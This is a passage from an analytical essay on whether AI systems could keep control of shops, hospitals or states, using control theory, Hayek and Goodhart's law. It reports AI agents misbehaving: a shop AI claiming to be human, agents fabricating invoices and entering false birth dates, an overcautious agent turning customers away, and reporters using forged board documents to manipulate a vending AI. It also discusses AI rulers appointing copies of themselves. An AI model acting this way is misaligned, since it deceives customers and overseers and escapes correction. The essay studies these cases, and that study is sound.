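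At the end of March, Claudius, the AI running the shop, invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Claudius stayed in charge of the shop throughout. By the standard of the argument from error, this was a recoverable error, but mostly because the shop's owners thought the experiment was worth continuing.

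Anthropic attributed many of the failures to poor tools and to a model trained to be agreeable. In later phases the partners gave the shop newer Claude models, better tools and an AI "chief executive" to supervise it, and its finances improved. By June 2026 a founder of Andon Labs thought that people could hardly do better. Andon Labs has an interest in that conclusion because it runs a platform for autonomous businesses. An office vending machine is also a very simple business. Even so, an AI manager that gave away its stock in 2025 had become at least arguably competitive with people in little more than a year.

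Another of these machines, in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, went bankrupt after reporters "systematically manipulated the bot into giving away its entire inventory for free", according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Their methods included forged board documents that suspended the AI supervisor's powers.

The usual calculation of how errors build up doesn't fit this kind of manipulation. Even if the model makes only one error in 1,000 decisions, customers can search for the one request that works, repeat it and tell their colleagues. Having several copies of the model vote may not help much, since an argument that works on one copy is likely to work on the others. A check outside the model would be more useful. If the shop's software had refused any sale below cost, or had confirmed changes of management with the real owners, a convincing story would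 not have been enough for the reporters to succeed.

Forged documents are a particular danger for a system that is supposed to stay in charge, because a system deceived about who its superiors are can let someone else control all its later decisions. An ordinary mistake only loses the shop some stock. Human staff fall for forged instructions too, but they can check with their boss in person.

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of shops with human employees. At Andon Market in San Francisco, the AI manager forgot its own policy on lateness. It also decided to dismiss a worker, but people reviewed that decision and carried it out. The AI therefore didn't have the final say, and the trial doesn't show whether staff would have accepted the dismissal from the AI alone. By September 2026, according to Slashdot's headline, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. An earlier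 PYMNTS report on the company's café in Stockholm, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), was much more favourable, but it covered only the opening weeks, when curiosity may attract customers regardless of who runs the café.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs chose the type of business for the AI to run in the shops, but in its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) the models had to think of their own. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and email. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a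 chatbot.

After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only about $65 advertising each business, would not agree to websites' terms of service on their behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Fable sold funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but its advertisements cost more than the sales brought in. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on them bought something, compared with a typical 4% for human-run businesses. Neon was the most independent of the three and twice entered a false date of birth on a sign-up form.

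Ranking the businesses by profit over three days rewards caution, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. Three days is also too short to show much about what the businesses might have become. New businesses with human founders usually lose money at first, because they pay for a website and advertisements before anyone has heard of them. MMM-Bench had no human founders for comparison. The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Andon Labs concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

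AI systems behaved worse in a rougher experiment. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 each, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done, and most of the others had spent much of the time idle. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately. In a real company, the bank or the police might have ended Qwen's control before the money ran out.

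### How a manager can lose money and stay in charge

The 15 businesses in MMM-Bench lost an average of $183 each. At that rate, $1,000 would last about two and a half weeks, but an owner could keep such a business open indefinitely for roughly $21,000 a year plus the cost of the model. That is less than many shops pay a single employee. An owner can therefore keep a bad AI manager in place cheaply, though the $21,000 figure is crude because new businesses spend heavily in their first days.

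Owners keep unprofitable operations going for many reasons. Anthropic kept Claudius because it wanted to learn from the failures. A parent company may support a loss-making branch for years, and a government may do the same for a hospital. An AI manager can therefore keep its position without making a profit, and a profitable one can still be replaced by a cheaper model or by a new owner who prefers people.

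An AI system could stay formally in charge of an institution for years and still have little control over how things turned out. If control means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, Claudius had some control over what the shop stocked and charged, but none over whether the shop made a profit, which was the goal its owners had set. Claudius even failed to carry out a decision of its own when it announced an end to discounts and then brought them back.

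The trials are too short to show how long an AI system could keep running a business. The simulations cover at most 500 days, and the longest-running real business opened only recently. The results also go out of date quickly. Grok 4.3 finished its year of Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7, released within the same year, made more than $10,000. CEO-BENCH's 16 models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. But high test scores haven't always carried over to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

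Longer trials of the same kind would still leave out most threats to a ruler. In the simulated companies, no rival attempted a takeover, no workers went on strike, and no new board arrived with different plans. In the real businesses, Andon Labs and Anthropic could stop the experiment whenever they liked and had people who could do the work without the AI. An institution that depended on its AI manager would not have those options.

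## How much a controller must know and be able to do

An AI system that never made a random error could still fail to control a hospital, because it might not detect a shortage of nurses or might have no way to fix it. Mathematicians have worked out minimums for what a controller must observe and be able to do. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone at the centre of a large organisation can know enough to run it.

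### Sixteen shortages and four responses

W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) quantifies requisite variety with a game on a grid. A disturbance determines the row, the controller sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. In the grids Ashby considered, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a controller that always makes the same move gets a different outcome for every disturbance. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, an outcome that appears at most once per column can cover at most *c* rows, so at least *r*/*c* different outcomes must remain whatever the controller does.

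Suppose that between 0 and 15 of a hospital's nurses are off sick each week, and that all 16 numbers are equally likely. An agency supplies replacements only in teams, so the budget system can hire 0, 4, 8 or 12 nurses. If it always hires the largest number that doesn't exceed the shortage, the hospital ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 nurses short. These are 16/4 = 4 possible outcomes, and no other rule or set of four hiring options could leave fewer.

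The same law holds for information, which engineers measure in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Sixteen equally likely shortages amount to 4 bits of uncertainty, and for grids like these Ashby's result is equivalent to

uncertainty in outcomes ≥ uncertainty in disturbances − *I*

where *I* is the information that the responses carry about the disturbances. Four responses can carry at most 2 bits, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, or four outcomes. *I* also falls if the system's reports are poor or its choices are partly random:

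| What the budget system can do | *I* | Outcomes left, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the exact shortage, has 16 team sizes | 4 bits | 1 |
| Sees the exact shortage, has four team sizes | 2 bits | 4 |
| Sees the exact shortage, has four team sizes, picks a wrong one at random 15% of the time | 1.15 bits | equivalent to about 7 |
| Learns only whether eight or more nurses are off, has 16 team sizes | 1 bit | 8 |

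Random mistakes therefore limit a controller in the same way as missing options or vague reports. Removing all the randomness from a system with four responses would restore it to four outcomes, but no more.

Four outcomes may be acceptable. If the wards run normally with up to three nurses missing, the four team sizes are enough. Ashby allowed for this with an extra term for slack, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls buffering. Here the slack is 2 bits, and 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. Spare staff can make up for a controller with few options, just as financial reserves can make its errors less dangerous.

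Ashby stressed that no invention could overturn the law, since it concerns only how entries can fit in a table. A cleverer AI model can enlarge its table by finding new responses or combining old ones, but the law still applies. The law is hard to apply to a real hospital because nobody can count the disturbances. A porters' strike, for example, could count as one disturbance or as a different one in each department. A hospital board can therefore use the law to show that a system with a single lever will fail, but not to determine whether a particular AI system has enough levers.

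### Does a good regulator need a model?

A controller needs a rule for choosing its response to what it observes. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that this rule has to be a model of the system it regulates. They called a regulator optimal if it made outcomes as predictable as possible. Suppose such a regulator sometimes met the same situation with two responses that led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards one of them would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given situation must therefore lead to the same outcome. It needs only one of them, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response for each situation.

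In the theorem, "model" means only that pairing of situations with responses. A card telling staff to hire four nurses when four to seven are off would count as a model, although nobody could use it to forecast next week's sickness. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the "most misleading" he had seen in mathematics. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani objects that a real model must make predictions its user can act on, and that the theorem gives no evidence that a regulator needs one. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that some regulators are equally successful without being models even in their sense, though these regulators are needlessly complicated.

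In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a corrected version of the theorem. Whenever a system can keep itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits indefinitely, an observer can interpret the system's internal states as beliefs that it updates as information arrives. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the system. The proof covers only systems without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say extending it to systems with randomness is not straightforward.

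So an AI system doesn't mathematically need a deep understanding of a hospital to run it. In CEO-BENCH, the hand-written rule beat every AI manager despite containing very little information about the simulated customers.

Conant and Ashby's distinction between reacting to errors and reacting to their causes is more useful in practice. A cow generates more heat when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin usually detect cold air first, so it starts generating heat before its blood temperature drops. A regulator that only reacts to errors can never eliminate them, because it needs an error to react to. A hospital that hires nurses only after its wards run short has this problem. It could hire them earlier if it tracked influenza in local schools.

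### One bit a month

Problems in institutions often make themselves worse. When a ward is short of nurses, the remaining ones work longer shifts, and more of them fall ill. The **data-rate theorem** from control theory gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to contain a deviation that grows in this way.

Suppose a maternity ward's spending is somewhere between £50,000 below target and £50,000 above it, and any deviation doubles each month. The range of possible deviations is £100,000 wide. Without any information, it would be more than £100 million wide after ten months.

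Suppose the budget system now receives one bit a month, which indicates whether spending is too high or too low. If spending is too high, the deviation lies between 0 and £50,000, so the system cuts £25,000 and leaves a range £50,000 wide. By the next month that range has doubled to £100,000 again. One bit a month exactly offsets the doubling but cannot also offset new surprises. If surprises add £10,000 to the range each month, it grows to £110,000, then £120,000, and keeps growing without limit. With two bits a month, the system can divide the range into quarters, and the width settles at £20,000 even with these surprises.

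However intelligent a controller is, it needs more than log₂ *a* bits of corrective information per period to control a deviation that multiplies by *a* in each period. If several deviations grow independently, their requirements add up. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, published general versions of this result in 2004 for linear systems, in which a deviation grows in proportion to its size.

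One bit is very little information compared with the thousands in a short email, but it has to be correct and about the deviation in question. A yes-or-no report that is wrong 11% of the time carries only half a bit, which is too little to contain the ward's spending. Late reports also make control harder. If the figures arrive after six weeks, the deviation has already grown to 2.8 times the size they show.

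*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. They argue that a better control policy won't help when the channel that brings corrective information is too narrow, so engineers should check the channel before they improve the policy. They also describe agents that receive the result of an action but ignore it and repeat their old plan. It is a position paper without experiments, but the advice to check the channel first follows from the mathematics.

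An AI system in charge of an institution will often be limited more by what it can observe and do than by how much it can compute. A current model can read a year of a hospital's invoices in an afternoon, but it won't learn that the lift to the maternity ward keeps sticking if nobody has reported it. If it correctly works out that the hospital needs 20 more midwives, it still has to wait years for colleges to train them. Computation is sometimes the main limit, as when the system has the data it needs to find the best rota for 3,000 staff.

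### Hayek's argument about knowledge

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no board could have that information. His argument has three parts, and anyone who thinks AI has made it obsolete would need to answer each one differently.

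Useful knowledge is dispersed among many people, and much of it is what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is travelling half empty today. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone having to collect them. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and people who use tin economise without knowing why it is scarce.

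Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully put it into words. An experienced midwife may sense that a labour is going wrong before she can say what she has noticed. Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".

Finally, some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People discovered they wanted one after they could buy it, so no survey could have collected that preference beforehand.

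Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, has extended the argument to AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he argues that planners will never have enough data for accurate predictions, and that prediction is hardest where the parts of a system influence one another, as people in an economy do.

These are strong reasons to doubt that an AI system could plan an economy well, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could stay in charge. Soviet planners allocated goods badly for about six decades, and the Communist Party ruled throughout. Acemoglu points out that a lack of information did not cause the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, since Stalin had enough to extract the grain. A ruler with crude goals needs much less knowledge than one who wants to satisfy millions of customers.

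Hayek's argument is also weaker inside a single hospital, which already runs on plans rather than prices. Its human managers don't know everything their nurses know either. An AI system that can act can also create knowledge by trying things. It could have launched the Walkman as an experiment, although a single institution can try fewer things at once than a hundred competing firms.

### AI and the pull towards headquarters

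Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens the case for local control by turning tacit local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and by letting headquarters process far more data.

Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as the managers of cafés in a chain. Each puts in effort that no contract can specify, like learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Whoever owns the ovens and premises has the final say over them. Ownership also affects how the parties divide the profits, which affects how hard they try.

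Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ (lambda) if headquarters owns everything. If she owns her café, she forgoes that gain, but she could produce a share α (alpha) of the value on her own if she fell out with headquarters. With two managers, the model's rule for dividing profits gives this fallback three times the weight of her joint work with headquarters. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more value if

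λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of the manager's effort by more than 60%. This condition applies only if she can pass her knowledge on to others. Otherwise, headquarters gains nothing from owning a café without its manager, and local ownership is always better, as Hayek concluded.

When there are *N* managers and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them, the condition becomes

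λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Take 40 hospitals with α again at 0.2. If the head office can keep track of ten, λ has to exceed 4.8. If an AI system lets it keep track of all 40, λ has to exceed only 1.2. (These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership could also win at lower values.)

Much of the evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to give away samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level", the chain's co-founder said. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

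The examples show that information technology can move decisions to the centre, but they come mostly from before modern AI and from businesses that sell standard goods. The retail figures are less relevant, because four firms could take over a market while letting local managers decide more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local people may keep an advantage in rare cases and turbulent periods, when a controller is most likely to lose control of an institution.

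Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could move decisions away from the centre. In a café chain, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply, while the local work is already written down in a manual. A café owner with a good AI system could forecast demand without the chain's help and leave the chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, so headquarters would not be alone in having it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards, but they think the centre still has the advantage where coordination matters most. If Goldfarb is right, a central AI system would have to deal with ward managers and suppliers who have capable AI systems of their own, and would therefore face a greater variety of disturbances.

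Later critics doubt that local knowledge can become data at all. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue against gathering knowledge for a central intelligence, describing productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held (quoted from the Wall Street Journal by the economics blogger DBx, 2026). The Cosmos Institute essay adds that somebody has to decide what to record. A bank might keep the transcript of a loan meeting but no record of the borrower's posture or pauses, and a model trained on those transcripts would lack the same information.

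This objection depends partly on how much the bank records, and it could record more because cameras are cheap. The essay concedes that driving, once a standard example of tacit skill, turned out to be learnable from data, but it holds that reading people's intentions is a different kind of task. One reader, whose reply appears on the Cosmos Institute page, answered that predictions of what AI can't do "have not had a great decade". The reader also observed that an argument against total central planning doesn't rule out a society far more centralised than today's. An AI system would not need to know everything to take over many decisions that people make now.

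### Making the institution simpler

A ruler who can't match the variety of an institution can reduce that variety. If a hospital gives every ward the same layout, equipment and shift pattern, it has fewer kinds of problem to deal with. Halving the number of equally likely disturbances reduces the variety by one bit, which helps as much as doubling the number of responses available to the ruler.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how states have done this. Officials imposed permanent surnames, uniform weights and measures, and land registers, which made people easier to tax and conscript. In 18th- and 19th-century Germany, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that they could count and value from a table. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did much worse because clearing away everything that wasn't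 timber had damaged the soil and the life that sustained it.

Standardisation discards information, some of which matters. Scott mentions the work-to-rule strike, in which employees bring a workplace to a halt by following its regulations exactly. This is possible because official rules work only when people quietly depart from them. If an AI system made nurses follow its procedures to the letter, its data would be tidier, but the hospital might run worse. People also change their behaviour to suit whatever the system measures.

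AI may reduce the need for standard forms, since a language model can read a nurse's handwritten notes whatever order they are in. Another reader on the Cosmos Institute page, who thought Scott more relevant than Hayek, expected states with such tools to plan much more ambitiously and do significant damage in the process.

A ruler can also let other people deal with the wards' variety instead of simplifying the wards. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who built on Ashby's work, argued that each level of an organisation should solve its own problems and pass up only what it can't handle. Chile's socialist government hired him in 1971 to help run its nationalised industries. Under Beer's design, factories sent in figures by telex, and software alerted a factory's own managers to anything unusual. Higher levels would hear about a problem only if the managers failed to fix it within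 a set time. During a lorry owners' strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the vehicles still running. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before the full system was working, so it never had a long trial.

Delegation makes an organisation more capable, but it leaves the centre with less control over details. A head office that hears only about unsolved problems doesn't know how its managers solved the others. They may have cut corners or pursued their own aims. Chin and colleagues' requirement that subsystems be aligned becomes more important with every decision the centre delegates.

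### When the subordinates are AI systems too

An AI system could delegate to copies of itself, putting one in each ward. Copies are cheap, need no training, and don't compete for promotion. Together they could make many more distinctions and choices than a single system at the top. Ashby's law applies to the whole hierarchy, so the copies' responses add to its variety as long as each copy acts on what it observes in its own ward.

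Wang and colleagues give another reason to use a hierarchy, which is that a system with a huge range of possible actions must spend effort choosing among them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add two reasons to make some decisions locally, even in an economy run entirely by AI: signals take time to travel, and no instructions can cover every contingency. But they also cite studies in which teams of AI agents did no better than a single strong one, so dividing the work has drawbacks.

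Running more copies of an AI system doesn't remove the limits on what it can sense and do. Forty copies running a hospital won't detect that a lift sticks if the lift has no sensor, and they can't train midwives any faster. Copies of one model also tend to overlook the same things, including when they vote.

For decisions within the wards, delegation avoids the limit on what the top system can process, but the top system then needs information about what its subordinates are doing. If each copy's conduct can drift from its instructions, and the drift doubles every month, the data-rate theorem requires more than one bit of corrective information a month about each copy. A thousand copies would need more than a thousand bits a month. Processing that much information is trivial, but obtaining it is difficult, because a copy that has misunderstood its instructions may honestly report that it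 is following them, and a second copy may share the misunderstanding. The top system would need evidence from outside the hierarchy, and much of that has to come from people.

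## How people change their behaviour in response

Unlike a boiler, which burns fuel the same way whether or not anyone measures it, the members of an institution learn what a controller measures and rewards, and they change what they do. If a hospital's budget system allocates nurses by the number of admissions each ward reports, the ward managers will soon know, and some will find ways to report more admissions.

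### Goodhart's law

Admissions may have been a good guide to workload for years, because more sick people meant more admissions and more work. Once the number of nurses on a ward depends on admissions, a manager can raise the figure by discharging a patient on Friday and readmitting her on Monday. This increases admissions without increasing the workload, so the figure becomes a worse guide.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in the 1970s, in work on monetary policy. Under **Goodhart's law**, a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. In the better-known version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

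The easier it is to change a figure without doing the work, the less reliable the figure becomes as a measure of that work. If the budget system rewards hand-washing and measures it by soap consumption, staff can pour soap down the sink. They would find it much harder to fake infection counts from an outside laboratory.

### Adapting, gaming and attacking

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) uses "gaming" only for strategic behaviour that makes people look more eligible for a favourable decision than they are. A hospital ward that wins extra money by actually shortening its waiting times has adapted honestly, as the system's owners wanted.

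People can also act strategically to correct a system's mistakes. A nurse who needs eight boxes of gloves may order twelve because she expects the system to cut her order. She gets only what her ward needs, but the system's records now overstate that need by half.

In an attack, somebody tries to make the system do things its rules forbid, as the reporters did when they sent an AI shopkeeper forged board documents. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and information as the same kind of text, so a model may follow instructions in a supplier's document as if they came from the model's owner. Developers can reduce the danger by limiting which sources the model takes instructions from and by requiring separate confirmation of large payments.

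### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Honest people can also make a system's data misleading by reacting to its decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction **performative** if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it estimates that she is likely to default, and the higher payments make her more likely to default.

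The usual remedy is to retrain the system on the new data, but those data are partly a result of its last prediction. Suppose the budget system forecasts a ward's weekly overtime and pays for the hours it forecasts. When it predicts θ (theta) hours, the true average is

10 + εθ

The ward can't avoid the first 10 hours. The rest is overtime that managers allow because the forecast has paid for it, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly they respond. Each week the system takes the latest average as its next forecast:

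| Forecast | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 2nd | 15 | 22 |
| 3rd | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4th | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5th | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10th | 19.98 | 260 |

When ε is 0.5, the forecasts settle at 20, because a forecast of 20 produces an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When ε is 1.2, perhaps because managers fear losing any hours they don't use, every forecast is too low and the shortfall grows by 20% a week. The growth stops only when the hospital runs out of money or staff.

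Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

In the general case, ε is the most that the data can shift when the system's settings change by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss function, the penalty that retraining is meant to minimise. γ (gamma) is the least that the penalty curves upwards around its lowest point, and β (beta) is the fastest that its slope can change as the settings or the data change. People must respond weakly enough that each round of retraining moves the system less than the round before. After each round, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ times its previous value. For the overtime forecasts, with squared error as the penalty, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1.

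If ε is too large, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to, and a stable point may not exist. Suppose a walk-in clinic publishes a daily forecast of "busy" or "quiet", and patients stay away when the forecast is "busy" and crowd in when it is "quiet". A system that learns from the previous day's attendance will be wrong every day.

A stable forecast can also lead to a poor outcome. At 20 hours the budget system forecasts overtime perfectly, but the hospital pays for twice as much as the ward needs. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable predictions can be far from the best available, even by the system's own measure of loss, and develops methods that account for people's responses from the start. A system designed to minimise overtime, with an accurate model of how the managers respond, would forecast zero. Its forecast would be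 wrong by 10 hours every week, but overtime would never rise above 10.

### Job applicants, drivers and city officials

Employers have long treated a cover letter written for a particular job as a sign of a good applicant. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effect of an AI cover-letter tool that Freelancer.com, an online labour market, gave to some workers. Their letters matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and was larger among experienced employers, who turned to applicants' work histories instead. Tailored letters lost much of their value as a signal even though no one cheated, since the platform itself supplied the tool.

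*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't win them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they put more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

Uber drivers have coordinated against the company's pricing software, which raises fares when too few drivers are available. A study publicised by the University of Warwick drew on interviews with drivers in London and New York and 1,012 posts from a drivers' forum. Some drivers arranged to switch off their apps together so that the software would detect a shortage. One wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge". The posts are good evidence that drivers tried this but weaker evidence of how much they earned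 from it.

Uber can change its formula too. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, the drivers' pay fell and became less predictable, they waited longer for jobs, and Uber's share of fares rose. Kala (2025) models how the company's algorithm could use the jobs drivers take over time to infer what they will accept. Neither study shows that Uber changed its prices to defeat the log-offs. But a driver who learns to exploit a pricing formula gains only until the company replaces it, and the company learns from the driver's behaviour in the meantime.

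China's air-quality monitoring is the best-documented case of a government and its local officials repeatedly adapting to each other. The central government judged city leaders partly on pollution, and the cities ran the monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* reports that when the government automated the monitors, recorded levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The rise suggests that local officials had been tampering with the figures.

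Officials kept tampering with the readings after monitoring was automated. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. Others cleaned the air, but mainly near the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* reports 3.2% less pollution next to automated monitors than farther away. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly listed measures, such as traffic restrictions, for the areas around monitors. This was partly honest adaptation, because people living near a monitor did get cleaner air, but the readings no longer represented the rest of the city.

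In 2016 the central government gave the monitoring stations to six private firms and paid the firms itself, so that cities could not influence them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began awarding other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had done so rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements didn't change. Officials also took less action against air pollution by firms within 15 kilometres of a station. The rise in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

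By a rough calculation, these contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them. The central government kept its power over the cities but repeatedly lost accurate information about them. An AI system in its place could have compared the stations' readings with satellite data every day, but it would still have needed somebody to replace a firm that reported false readings.

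### Rulers whose subjects hide their views

This problem is especially bad for a ruler who punishes dissent, because citizens who fear punishment pretend to be content. The economist Timur Kuran calls this **preference falsification**. The ruler wants to know how many opponents there are, but silencing them makes them harder to count. Some authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls for this reason.

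The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI would remove the difficulty, because a government could gather all its information in one place and have machines interpret it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Henry Farrell summarises their argument that officials distort any figures that affect their careers, that machine learning can't repair this political problem, and that a closed society has few critics to point out when its algorithms are reinforcing their own mistakes. He describes these as plausibility claims.

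In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a similar argument using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real censorship model from a Chinese company. Training on more censored posts hardly improved the model's accuracy. Training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could write more freely, improved it significantly. Yang reports that accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people start writing things they had previously kept to themselves, so the model has seen few examples of them.

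The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes the same weakness in censorship systems, although these systems can scan huge numbers of posts and block many before they spread. Yang (2024) warns in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that a ruler can also use data from abroad. Leading language models already learn from text written in many countries, so the blind spot may be smaller now than in Yang's experiment. But foreign data are an imperfect substitute, and an AI system that ruled everywhere would have no free country to get data from.

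Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) add an arithmetic argument in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in 1,000 will be right. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would raise only about ten false alarms, so their conclusion that no amount of computing power can change this is too strong. But that accuracy is hard to reach when the real threats are few and try to look like everybody else.

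AI helps rulers more when they already know whom they are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it can recognise known individuals and filter predictable content. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and concluded that the technology entrenches the regime. The political scientist Molly Roberts, interviewed in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, thinks AI could let governments rely less on officials with interests of their own, but she expects citizens to keep adapting. Reported pollution jumped after China automated its monitors, which supports her point about officials, and the later rounds support her expectation that people will adapt.

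But a ruler may not need good information to stay in power. One reader replied to Farrell that the Chinese government has ruled since 1949 without especially reliable data on public opinion, and attributed its survival to a loyal elite and close ties between party and army. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop the practice, and the government put down the protests of January 2026 by force.

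Poor information may still lead a ruler into a fatal error. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, who therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, gets worse advice and makes more mistakes. An AI ruler could avoid this trade-off by appointing copies of itself, which might be both loyal and competent but would tend to share its misjudgements.

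In a hospital, the punishment may be only a smaller budget. If the system cuts the budget of every ward that reports a mistake, wards will stop reporting mistakes, and the drop in recorded mistakes will look like an improvement.

### Checks that people can't predict

A controller can make gaming less attractive by checking at random. Suppose a manager gains *g* by padding an order if nobody notices, and loses *F* if a check exposes her. If the system checks a share *q* of orders at random, padding doesn't pay on average when

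*q* > *g* / (*g* + *F*)

If someone stands to gain £500 by padding an order and to lose £4,500 if caught, the system has to check more than 10% of orders at random to deter them. Checking every tenth order in a fixed sequence would take almost the same amount of work, but they could safely pad the other nine.

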